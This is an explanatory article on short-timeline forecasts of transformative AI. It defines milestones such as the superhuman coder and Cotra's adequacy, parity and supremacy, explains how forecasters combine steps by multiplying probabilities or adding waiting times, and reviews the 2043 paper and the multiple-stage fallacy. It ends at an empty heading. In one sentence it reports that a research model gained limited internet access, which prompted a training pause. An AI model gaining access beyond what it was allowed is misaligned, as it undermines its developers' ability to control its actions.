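# Milestones in short-timeline forecasts of transformative AI, and how sceptics test them

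## What a timeline forecast is, and why it is split into milestones

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. An AI timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI, or some other specified AI capability, will arrive. Forecasters usually express a timeline as a probability distribution over dates rather than a single year. A "short timeline" puts the arrival within a few years, often about five, though there is no agreed cut-off.

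The best-known short-timeline forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a story about how AI might go from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superhuman systems within a few years, with an impact over the next decade greater than the Industrial Revolution's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the group behind the scenario, the AI Futures Project, which has revised its dates several times since. Its revision of 10 November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive during 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. Many other forecasters still give timelines of decades.

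### Median, most likely year and 80% range

Much of the confusion about these forecasts comes from mixing up the numbers that summarise them. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster spreads the probability for some capability like this:

| Arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
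| 2036 to 2045 | 15% (1.5% a year) | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | 100% |

The most likely year, or mode, is 2028, since no other single year gets as much as 20%. The median is about the middle of 2030, when the running total of probability reaches 50%. The 80% range leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, so it runs from the end of 2027 to the end of 2045. The mode comes before the median because the distribution has a long tail of late dates but cannot extend into the past.

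Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a November 2025 note that 2027, the year in the title of *AI 2027*, was their most likely year (the mode) at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander, a co-author, had already said so on launch day in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He gave Kokotajlo's median as 2028, placed the other authors' medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

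Several newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians and so overstated how much later the forecasts had become. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares medians with medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. The median of Eli Lifland, another author, moved from 2031 to the start of 2035.

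*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the supplement that dates the scenario's coding milestone, gives very wide ranges. Lifland's median is 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050, and Nikola Jurkovic's is 2028, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2040. An uneventful 2027 would refute neither forecast. Anyone who wants to test such a forecast before the 2040s needs to check something other than the final date.

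### Asking for the date in one step

The simplest way to get a timeline is to ask people for one. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Respondents to this kind of survey pair years with probabilities. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement calls.

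Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of almost seventy years is hard to explain. The expected dates for human-level performance were also one to five decades earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only fourteen months before.

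Researchers' forecasts of more concrete feats can be far off too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd contrasts this with the AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem that OpenAI published in September 2026.

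A timeline forecast also depends on what event the respondents are dating. The newest large survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports answers on AGI given in spring 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) and members of the public. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score AGI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outdoes the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The median answer under that definition was 2050. Lee contrasts that definition with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so a year from now people could score the prediction as right or wrong as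 they preferred.

A one-step forecast also records little of the reasoning behind it. In 2021 Lifland more or less adopted someone else's timeline for transformative AI, with about a 50% chance by 2060. By mid-2024 Lifland's median for AGI was 2035. In the AI Futures Project post, which goes through each change, Lifland admits to having forgotten exactly why the forecast moved from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035, but suggests time spent around people with shorter timelines as one possible reason.

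Direct judgement is still useful because it can take in considerations that nobody knows how to model, and forecasters who build models also rely on it. For example, the two models in *Timelines Forecast* gave Lifland medians of 2027 and 2028 for the coding milestone, but Lifland published a forecast of 2030, partly because he suspected the models were missing something.

### Why forecasters split the question

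"Transformative AI" describes an effect on the whole world, and no test run on a model today can measure how far off that effect is. But a tester can give an AI a programming job or a research problem, see whether it succeeds, and compare its result with a skilled person's.

Coding and research also matter for the later milestones, because AI research consists largely of writing software, running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI took over that work, progress would speed up on everything still missing, including abilities unrelated to programming. A short timeline therefore depends heavily on when AI research is automated, and the later milestones follow quickly if the argument is right. The argument is disputed. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, wrote that some people expect automated AI research to bring economically transformative acceleration, while others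 doubt such dramatic effects. It then ran a small pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to find out where they disagreed most.

The usual chain of milestones starts with AI that finishes long tasks reliably, goes on to fully automated coding and then automated research, and ends with AI better than top experts in every field. Observers could see whether each milestone happens. If someone predicts only "AGI in 2032", nobody learns much about whether the forecast is right until 2032. If the same person also predicts that AI will replace an AI company's programmers by 2028, and the company still depends on them in 2029, that counts against the forecast. Milestones also show where two people disagree. One may doubt that automated coding is near, while the other accepts the date but doubts that automated research will follow.

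A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI models with one another and often with people. Once the best models score close to the maximum, the benchmark is "saturated" and researchers can no longer use it to tell those models apart.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as editing files, running programs or using a website, and adjusts to the results. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. The coding agents in *AI 2027* take instructions through a company's messaging software, as an employee would, and change code on their own.

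Epoch AI, a research group, says benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one number for general capability, with more credit for doing well on harder benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the underlying method, which gives every model a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve in *C* − *D* and passes the halfway point where the two are equal. Models that took different tests can be compared as long as enough other models link those tests. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. To give these values concrete meaning, Epoch AI publishes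 curves that convert them into expected scores on particular benchmarks.

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computation as before, and its new methods need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Forecasters use the measure to track progress in hardware and algorithms on a single scale.

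### Benchmarks plus gaps

One common way to date a milestone is to start from a benchmark and add time for whatever the benchmark leaves out. Lifland and Jurkovic developed this "benchmarks plus gaps" argument for AI research. The forecaster picks a milestone, finds the benchmark closest to it, and extends the trend in scores to estimate when models will saturate it. The forecaster then lists the differences between passing that test and doing the real job, and estimates how long each will take to overcome. If saturation falls in mid-2026 and three gaps take six, twelve and six months, the forecast is mid-2028. Finally, the forecaster adjusts the date for AI speeding up the work along the way.

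For the coding milestone in *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic started from RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of realistic AI engineering tasks on which people had worked for up to eight hours. They then added time for the ways real work at an AI company differs from the benchmark. The projects last longer, the codebases are far bigger, and there are no ready-made tests to show whether the program works. Several projects depend on one another, some of the skills are specific to the company, and the AI has to work much faster and more cheaply than the company's engineers. The forecasters also added time for gaps they had not thought of.

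Listing the gaps can lengthen a timeline. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from late 2022 until February 2025, when Kokotajlo moved it to 2028 and gave this argument as the main reason.

The method is weakest in estimating how fast models will cross the gaps. AI companies train their models to do well on the things they can measure, so measurable skills tend to improve fastest. Gaps often remain because nobody has found a good way to measure the missing ability, such as judgement about what matters in a messy project or the ability to work for days without supervision. A forecaster who assumes that such abilities improve as fast as benchmark scores will get dates that are too early. The list of gaps may also be too short, because users sometimes discover what a model lacks only after it has passed the test. Lifland and Jurkovic concede that they had reasonable data on only two of their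 gaps, the length of tasks and the cost and speed of the work, and estimated the others much less rigorously. The method improves over time, because forecasters can replace their guesses with measured speeds as models cross, or fail to cross, each gap.

### How a sceptic tests a step

The basic way to test a forecast is to pick one milestone and check whether present models are on schedule to reach it. Sometimes sceptics must first make the claim more specific. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that description more concrete before explaining why its author doubted the date.

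Forecasters can run the same check on their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with events and found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to roughly 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. The scenario fits the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence into 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, a fairly modest delay by the standards of the surveys.

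An observation can also move the forecast dates earlier. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that most of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% in their most aggressive model-based forecast. They said METR's report was the biggest single reason they moved their forecast for automated research into 2027.

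Meeting milestones on schedule will not persuade every sceptic, because some never disputed the schedule. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still hold a long timeline, if they think the scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Its example is Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades and differs from Lifland on this point. Another saturated benchmark would do little to settle that disagreement. Evidence from real work would bear on it more directly, such as whether programmers finish their projects sooner with AI and whether an AI can carry a research question through to a sound result.

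## How the milestones are defined

In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland why *AI 2027* has superhuman AI arriving so soon. Lifland first asked which kind of superhuman AI he meant, since the answer depends on the milestone. Two people can both predict "automated AI research" but mean capabilities that would arrive years apart. The timing depends heavily on how cheaply the AI has to work and whether people may still help it.

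### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The earliest milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Under Lifland and Jurkovic's definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must, on average, finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task, so an agent that writes code quickly but then spends hours repairing it could fail.

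A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents, each able to finish in one day a job that takes the company's best engineer 30 working days. Together the agents would do as much work as 180,000 copies of that engineer, or 900 for every engineer on the staff. They would use 5% of the company's computing power, leaving the rest for training models and running experiments.

The definition of an SC does not include research taste, which is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Lifland and Jurkovic still expected the first SC to have at least as much of it as a typical researcher at a leading company. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide AI research into choosing experiments and carrying them out, which is mostly coding. They expect coding to come first because code is easier to check than a research idea and offers far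 more examples to learn from. With an SC, human scientists would still direct the agents and experiments would still take time to run, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that making coding about 100 times faster would speed up algorithmic progress only about fivefold.

By December 2025 the group had changed its headline milestone to the automated coder (AC). A leading company has an AC if it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the AC more exactly as AI that, using 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much coding done alone as the human programmers would without any AI. The company may still be slower with only the AI than it was with both.

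The group says AC has a weaker efficiency requirement than SC. An AC only has to replace the human programmers, while an SC has to supply the equivalent of 900 top engineers for each of them. An AI could therefore match every programmer and still be too slow or too expensive to count as an SC. In 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the time needed to close the gap in cost and speed alone was about seven months. That gap doesn't matter to anyone who mainly wants to know when AI companies will stop depending on human programmers. AC also falls at a natural break in the group's newer model, where the next stage depends mainly on how quickly AI gains research taste.

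The group also weakened the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A SAR originally had to do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. Since December 2025 it has only had to match what the company's researchers would achieve if each were as good as the best of them. It must also qualify as an AC. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues gave a rough test of whether a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than do without AI and employ the best human researchers in the world.

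*AI 2027* defines its next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's abilities spread around the average. The AI must be twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median researcher. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above the median.

These milestones all concern AI research, but top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which the AI Futures Project also calls AGI, extends to virtually all cognitive tasks. To define it, the group imagines placing the system in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, which excludes work such as plumbing and nursing. There might not be enough chips to do all these jobs at once,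 so it only has to be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power.

Superintelligence has to do the same jobs, and its lead over the best human has to be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. Professions differ in size and in whom they attract, so the median professional would be a different standard in each one. The group therefore imagines giving professional training to everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance test, and uses the median of that population.

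In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in August, the superintelligent AI researcher in November and superintelligence in December. These dates come from the ending in which the companies keep racing. AC and TED-AI were added later and have no date in the scenario. The August date is for the older, more demanding definition of SAR. Lifland and colleagues' later forecast of SAR in 2027 uses an easier definition, so the two forecasts agree less closely than the matching year makes it seem.

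### Cotra's six milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra asks how much output a sector of the economy would lose if all the people were removed from it. In every major sector, the answer has always been 100%. Farms have tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve.

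A sector reaches "adequacy" when its machines can first produce something without people, however slowly and badly, so that removing the people would cut output by less than 100%. Adequacy does not depend on how much the sector would lose without its machines. Cotra thinks farmers who had to work like medieval peasants would lose well over 90% of their yields, but farm machinery still falls short of adequacy because it produces nothing without farmers.

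In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, because agents left to themselves would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, because tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field slightly over several years. The point at which AI reaches adequacy will be hard to spot, since no company would hand its research over to AI that could only just do it.

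AI reaches "parity" in a sector when losing the AI would slow the sector down more than losing all the people would, though people may still be much better at many parts of the work. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra's example is chess, where computers playing alone would win more games for the money than teams of computers and people. A human partner can avoid doing harm by accepting every move the computer suggests, but then only adds to the cost.

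Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% figure fairly arbitrary and places the milestone somewhat beyond parity.

Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. She expects these two domains to set the pace for everything else. AI production includes chips, the factories that make them, the makers of the factories' equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. AI could reach the research milestones running only in data centres, but the production milestones also require robots and a wide range of physical skills. Cotra expects the AI that comes out of automated research to learn such skills from far less data than present systems need. She argues that at supremacy in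 AI production, people would be worse than useless at almost any physical goal whose success an outsider could check, such as launching something into space or mining ore.

The production milestones draw much stronger scepticism. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate when AI could keep growing its own population if every human died, a point close to adequacy in AI production. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, while Lee believes it might never happen.

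Cotra writes that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Counting from April 2026, her own rough forecast was adequacy in AI research within about two years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. That puts supremacy about five years away, more than twice as far as adequacy. The same three-year gap would make little difference to a forecaster who expected adequacy in 2060.

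Other forecasters define the milestone by the share of the work that AI does. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 99% automation of AI research and development. In that model the total supply of research labour, before diminishing returns, is *L*/(1 − *f*), where *L* is human labour and *f* is the automated share. At *f* = 0.99 each person gets as much done as 100 people would without AI. But if *L* is zero, the total is also zero. A company could therefore automate 99% of its research and still not reach adequacy, because the last 1% would not get done without people.

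### The companies' own milestones

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly set two goals, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. By September 2026 the company would have an AI assistant that could do research at the level of an intern, and by March 2028 it would have a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced that the company had met the intern goal, defines the intern as a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research while people direct it. Some of these would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days. The March 2028 goal is an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

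OpenAI's two definitions set no success rate, cost limit or limit on how often a person may step in, and both keep people in charge. OpenAI could therefore meet both goals and still need all its researchers, whereas a company with an SAR could do without its own. The 2028 goal is also loose enough that outsiders may disagree about whether OpenAI has met it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated research rather than a target. Crossing it calls for stronger precautions. Under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to automated research.

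Anthropic counts an acceleration as dramatic if it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, so it can cross the threshold before anyone has measured a doubling. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and double the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must point towards still greater acceleration.

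Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. Two such years multiply it by 81, so the company would need roughly an 81-fold increase, rather than an 18-fold one, in a single year to double its rate of progress.

Anthropic had to revise this wording more than once. Under the July version, it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by as much, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic wants to catch the start of rapid self-improvement, and it concedes that this has been hard to define precisely.

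### Three kinds of test

The lay-off test behind AC and SAR, like Cotra's parity, compares what AI would achieve alone with what people would achieve alone. A company that would lose more output without its AI than without its programmers should prefer to lay off the programmers, so AC is roughly parity for software engineering. SAR is more demanding than parity in AI research because the AI has to beat the world's best researchers, not just the company's own.

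No company will face this choice, because it can keep both its staff and its AI. Outsiders can watch whether it keeps hiring programmers, but it might do so for a long time after AC because they still add something. In practice, the lay-off test means asking well-placed people what they would give up, and they may misjudge how much the AI is helping them.

Measuring the loss of output has the same difficulty, since no company will remove its staff to find out, but it gives a finer scale. Two companies could both rather lose their researchers than their AI systems. If one would lose 60% of its progress without the researchers and the other 5%, only the second would be close to running on its own.

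The speed of progress is easier to observe, because researchers can compare new models with old ones and don't have to imagine a lab without human staff. The cause is harder to work out, since a company that doubles its computing power and its staff may speed up without any help from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI might have to make researchers about ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. That figure is very uncertain, as Cotra says. Progress also depends on computing power, both for training and for experiments, and new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Even if AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they may still be doing something it cannot, in which case progress would stop without them.

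### One system, different verdicts

Imagine an AI company a few years from now, and call its pace of progress 100 when people and AI work together. The pace would fall to 50 without its people and to 30 without its AI. The world's best researchers would manage 60 without AI. Before AI helped much, the company's fastest sustained pace was 80, but since then the easy discoveries have run out and its supply of chips has grown more slowly.

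The AI does all the company's programming. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run five agents for each of its engineers, and each agent works four times as fast as the best engineer. The AI also finishes well-defined research tasks that would take a person a week. It makes too many mistakes to replace lawyers or accountants, and it cannot run a chip factory.

| Definition | Result | Reason |
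|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Passes | It completes well-defined tasks lasting several days |
| Automated coder | Passes | The company would rather lose its programmers than its coding agents |
| Superhuman coder | Fails | It has 5 agents per engineer at 4 times the speed, and needs 30 at 30 times |
| Adequacy in AI research | Passes | Half the progress continues without people |
| Parity in AI research | Passes | Losing the AI costs 70 points, losing the people costs 50 |
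| Cotra's earlier "full automation" | Fails | Progress drops by 50% without people, and the limit is 25% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Fails | The best human team would reach 60, the AI alone 50 |
| Supremacy in AI research | Fails | Progress would fall, not rise, if the people left |
| Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" | Fails | A pace of 100 is not double the earlier 80 |
| Adequacy in AI production | Fails | Chip factories would stop without people |
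| TED-AI | Fails | It cannot do most remote jobs |

The table omits OpenAI's automated AI researcher because whether that milestone has been met depends on how much supervision OpenAI would allow. It is also debatable whether Anthropic's milestone has been met by its other route, replacing all the research staff. Without people, the company would progress at half its present pace, but still faster than its staff could without AI.

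Whether the company meets the threshold for acceleration depends on its supply of chips as well as its AI. Its pace of 100 is more than three times the 30 it could expect without AI, so it easily passes one of Anthropic's two comparisons, but it fails the comparison with its own past. If its supply of chips had grown faster, the same AI might have helped it reach 160 and cross the threshold.

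## How the steps combine into a date

Forecasters can combine the steps in two ways. They can pick a year, estimate the chance that each step will have happened by then, and multiply the chances. Or they can estimate how long each step will take and add up the times.

### Multiplying probabilities

Suppose a capability depends on five independent steps, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of happening by 2035. The chance that all five happen by then is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the capability is unlikely to arrive by 2035 even though each step is likely.

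The calculation is only right if each 80% is a conditional probability, meaning the chance of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can cause large errors if each probability isn't conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose someone thinks automated coding has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and automated research has a 20% chance. Multiplying the two gives a 6% chance of both. But under the AI Futures Project's definitions, an AI that can replace a company's researchers must also be able to replace its programmers, so the chance of both is 20%. The probability of automated research given automated coding is therefore 20/30, or about 67%.

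### Adding waiting times

In the other method, the forecaster assigns each step a probability distribution for how long it might take. A computer draws a random time for each step, adds the times, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle total gives the median forecast, and the share of runs that finish before 2030 is the chance of arrival before 2030. The same runs give the chance of arrival before any other date, whereas multiplication gives the chance for only one date.

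It is tempting to skip the simulation and add the medians, but this usually gives a date that is too early. Take two independent steps, where work on the second cannot begin until the first is complete. Each has an exponential waiting time with a median of one year, which means that however long the step has already taken, there is an even chance that it will finish within the next year. The chance that both steps finish within *t* years is

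1 − 2^(−*t*) × (1 + *t* ln 2)

The chance that both steps are finished within two years is only 40%. The median for the pair is about 2.4 years, because delays can be much longer than savings. On average, a step that finishes before its median is about half a year early, while one that overruns is almost a year and a half late. With five such steps, the median is about 6.7 years rather than five.

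Careless multiplication can make a forecast too high as well as too low, as the same example shows. Each step has a 75% chance of finishing within two years of its start, and 75% of 75% is 56%. But the true chance of finishing both within two years is 40%, because the second step has only the time left after the first finishes.

The result also depends on how the steps are related. These are the medians for the same two steps under different assumptions:

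| Relation between the steps | Median time |
|---|---|
| One after the other, independent | 2.4 years |
| One after the other, both always taking equally long | 2.0 years |
| One after the other, the second at double speed | 1.8 years |
| Both needed, but they can run at the same time | 1.8 years |
| Either one is enough | 0.5 years |

The waiting times for two steps are positively correlated if a long wait for one makes a long wait for the other more likely. This could happen if the same weakness, such as an inability to learn on the job, held AI back in both coding and research. Positive correlation makes very early and very late dates more likely, because a short wait for one step is less likely to offset a long wait for another. In the example, the 80% range runs from 0.8 to 5.6 years if the waits are independent, and from 0.3 to 6.6 years if they are always equal. Lifland and Jurkovic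 used positively correlated waits in their simulation for *AI 2027* because they thought the difficulties of the capabilities were probably related.

If two steps can happen at the same time, the forecaster should count only the longer one. For example, robots can improve while researchers work on better algorithms, so adding the two times would give a date that is too late. Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this problem by making each milestone strictly harder than the one before, so that AI has to reach them in order.

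One step may also speed up the next, as short-timeline forecasters expect automated coding to do for research.

### The 2043 paper

The best-known sceptical use of multiplication is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which had defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took that to mean less than $25 an hour and listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043:

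| Event | Probability, given the events above it |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
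| AI itself does not cause a derailing delay | 90% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The five technical events alone have a joint probability of about 1.1%, and the risks of derailment cut that by more than half. To reach 10% overall, the ten probabilities would have to average about 79%, where the paper's average about 58%. (These are geometric averages, the kind that suits multiplication.)

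The paper's definition of transformative AGI is much harder to meet than most of the milestones in short-timeline forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected enormous progress in AI, but they did not count superhuman AI as transformative AGI if it was expensive, or if it was cheap but uneven in its abilities. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without meeting their definition, because it might be unable to do physical work.

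Three years later, the paper is mainly of historical interest, but there is now new evidence about several of its steps. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 makes its 60% estimate for the algorithms step look low, though solving mathematics problems is still far from doing nearly all valuable tasks.

The 16% for cost is probably the estimate that now looks most out of date. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A typical calculation would take a world expert up to about a day, and at $25 an hour, $3 pays for about seven minutes of human work. AI that could do everything might not be as cheap. Raising the probabilities for algorithms and cost to 90% each, and leaving the others unchanged, would give an overall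 probability of 3.4%.

The evidence on learning is more mixed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used self-driving cars as one example of how slowly AI learns physical jobs. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week. But reaching that point took many years, so the cars are weak evidence that AI learns faster than people. In November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, a small example of regulators slowing the technology down.

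AI has also caused a brief delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. An eleven-day pause matters little to a twenty-year forecast. The risks of war, pandemic and depression last until 2043, so three years of evidence cannot settle them.

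### The multiple-stage fallacy

The standard objection to this kind of argument predates the paper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, made it in a Facebook post now online as *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He was criticising an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while the probability on prediction markets was 74%.

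Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably failed to make the later probabilities conditional on Trump passing the earlier stages. Silver should have imagined how strong a candidate Trump would look after passing four stages, but he seems to have used the candidate of August 2015 throughout. Yudkowsky added that even people who know about this problem tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through it.

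Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the charge. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world does, and would also run higher risks of regulation and war. It is still hard to know whether they adjusted enough. Their estimate for robots, for example, should assume that AI already learns faster than people and works for less than $25 an hour. Such AI would presumably help a great deal in designing robots. But it could not help make the chips if developers need a vast number of new ones before they can train it.

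Yudkowsky's next complaint was that people leave out alternative routes. Every step in a chain is necessary, but in practice success in one place might make up for failure in another. More efficient algorithms could compensate for a shortage of chips, for instance. Suppose the outcome depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each as likely to be a given amount above its average as the same amount below. The sum has an even chance of being above its average. Someone who required all five to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32, or about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid this error by keeping their steps general, so that no step depended on a particular algorithm or design.

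People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If an event has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will get at most 60%, and could push the answer as low as they liked by adding steps. This objection is weaker against the 2043 paper than one might expect, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same method for 2100 and got 41%. Ten steps must average about 91% to give that result, so the number of steps alone did not push the 2043 estimate below 1%.

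*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) defends multiplying. Yudkowsky's worst example was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that cryonics had only one plausible route to success. He admitted that an early version included so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which was too high. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine properly that all the earlier steps have succeeded, and saw this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

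Kaufman still thought that breaking a question down beats guessing the answer, partly because it counters the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take. He pointed out that businesses use the same method, with fair success, to predict what share of people will complete a process such as visiting a website, signing up and paying. But businesses can measure how many people get through each stage, whereas each AI milestone will happen only once.

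So having many stages is not enough to discredit a forecast. A critic needs to show that a particular probability was estimated without assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, that a step is unnecessary, or that a step was given a middling probability when it should have a high one. Merging neighbouring steps and estimating them again as one is a useful check. If someone thinks the 2043 paper's five technical events have a 10% chance of all happening, but gets 1% by multiplying their separate estimates, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

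### When a story seems too likely

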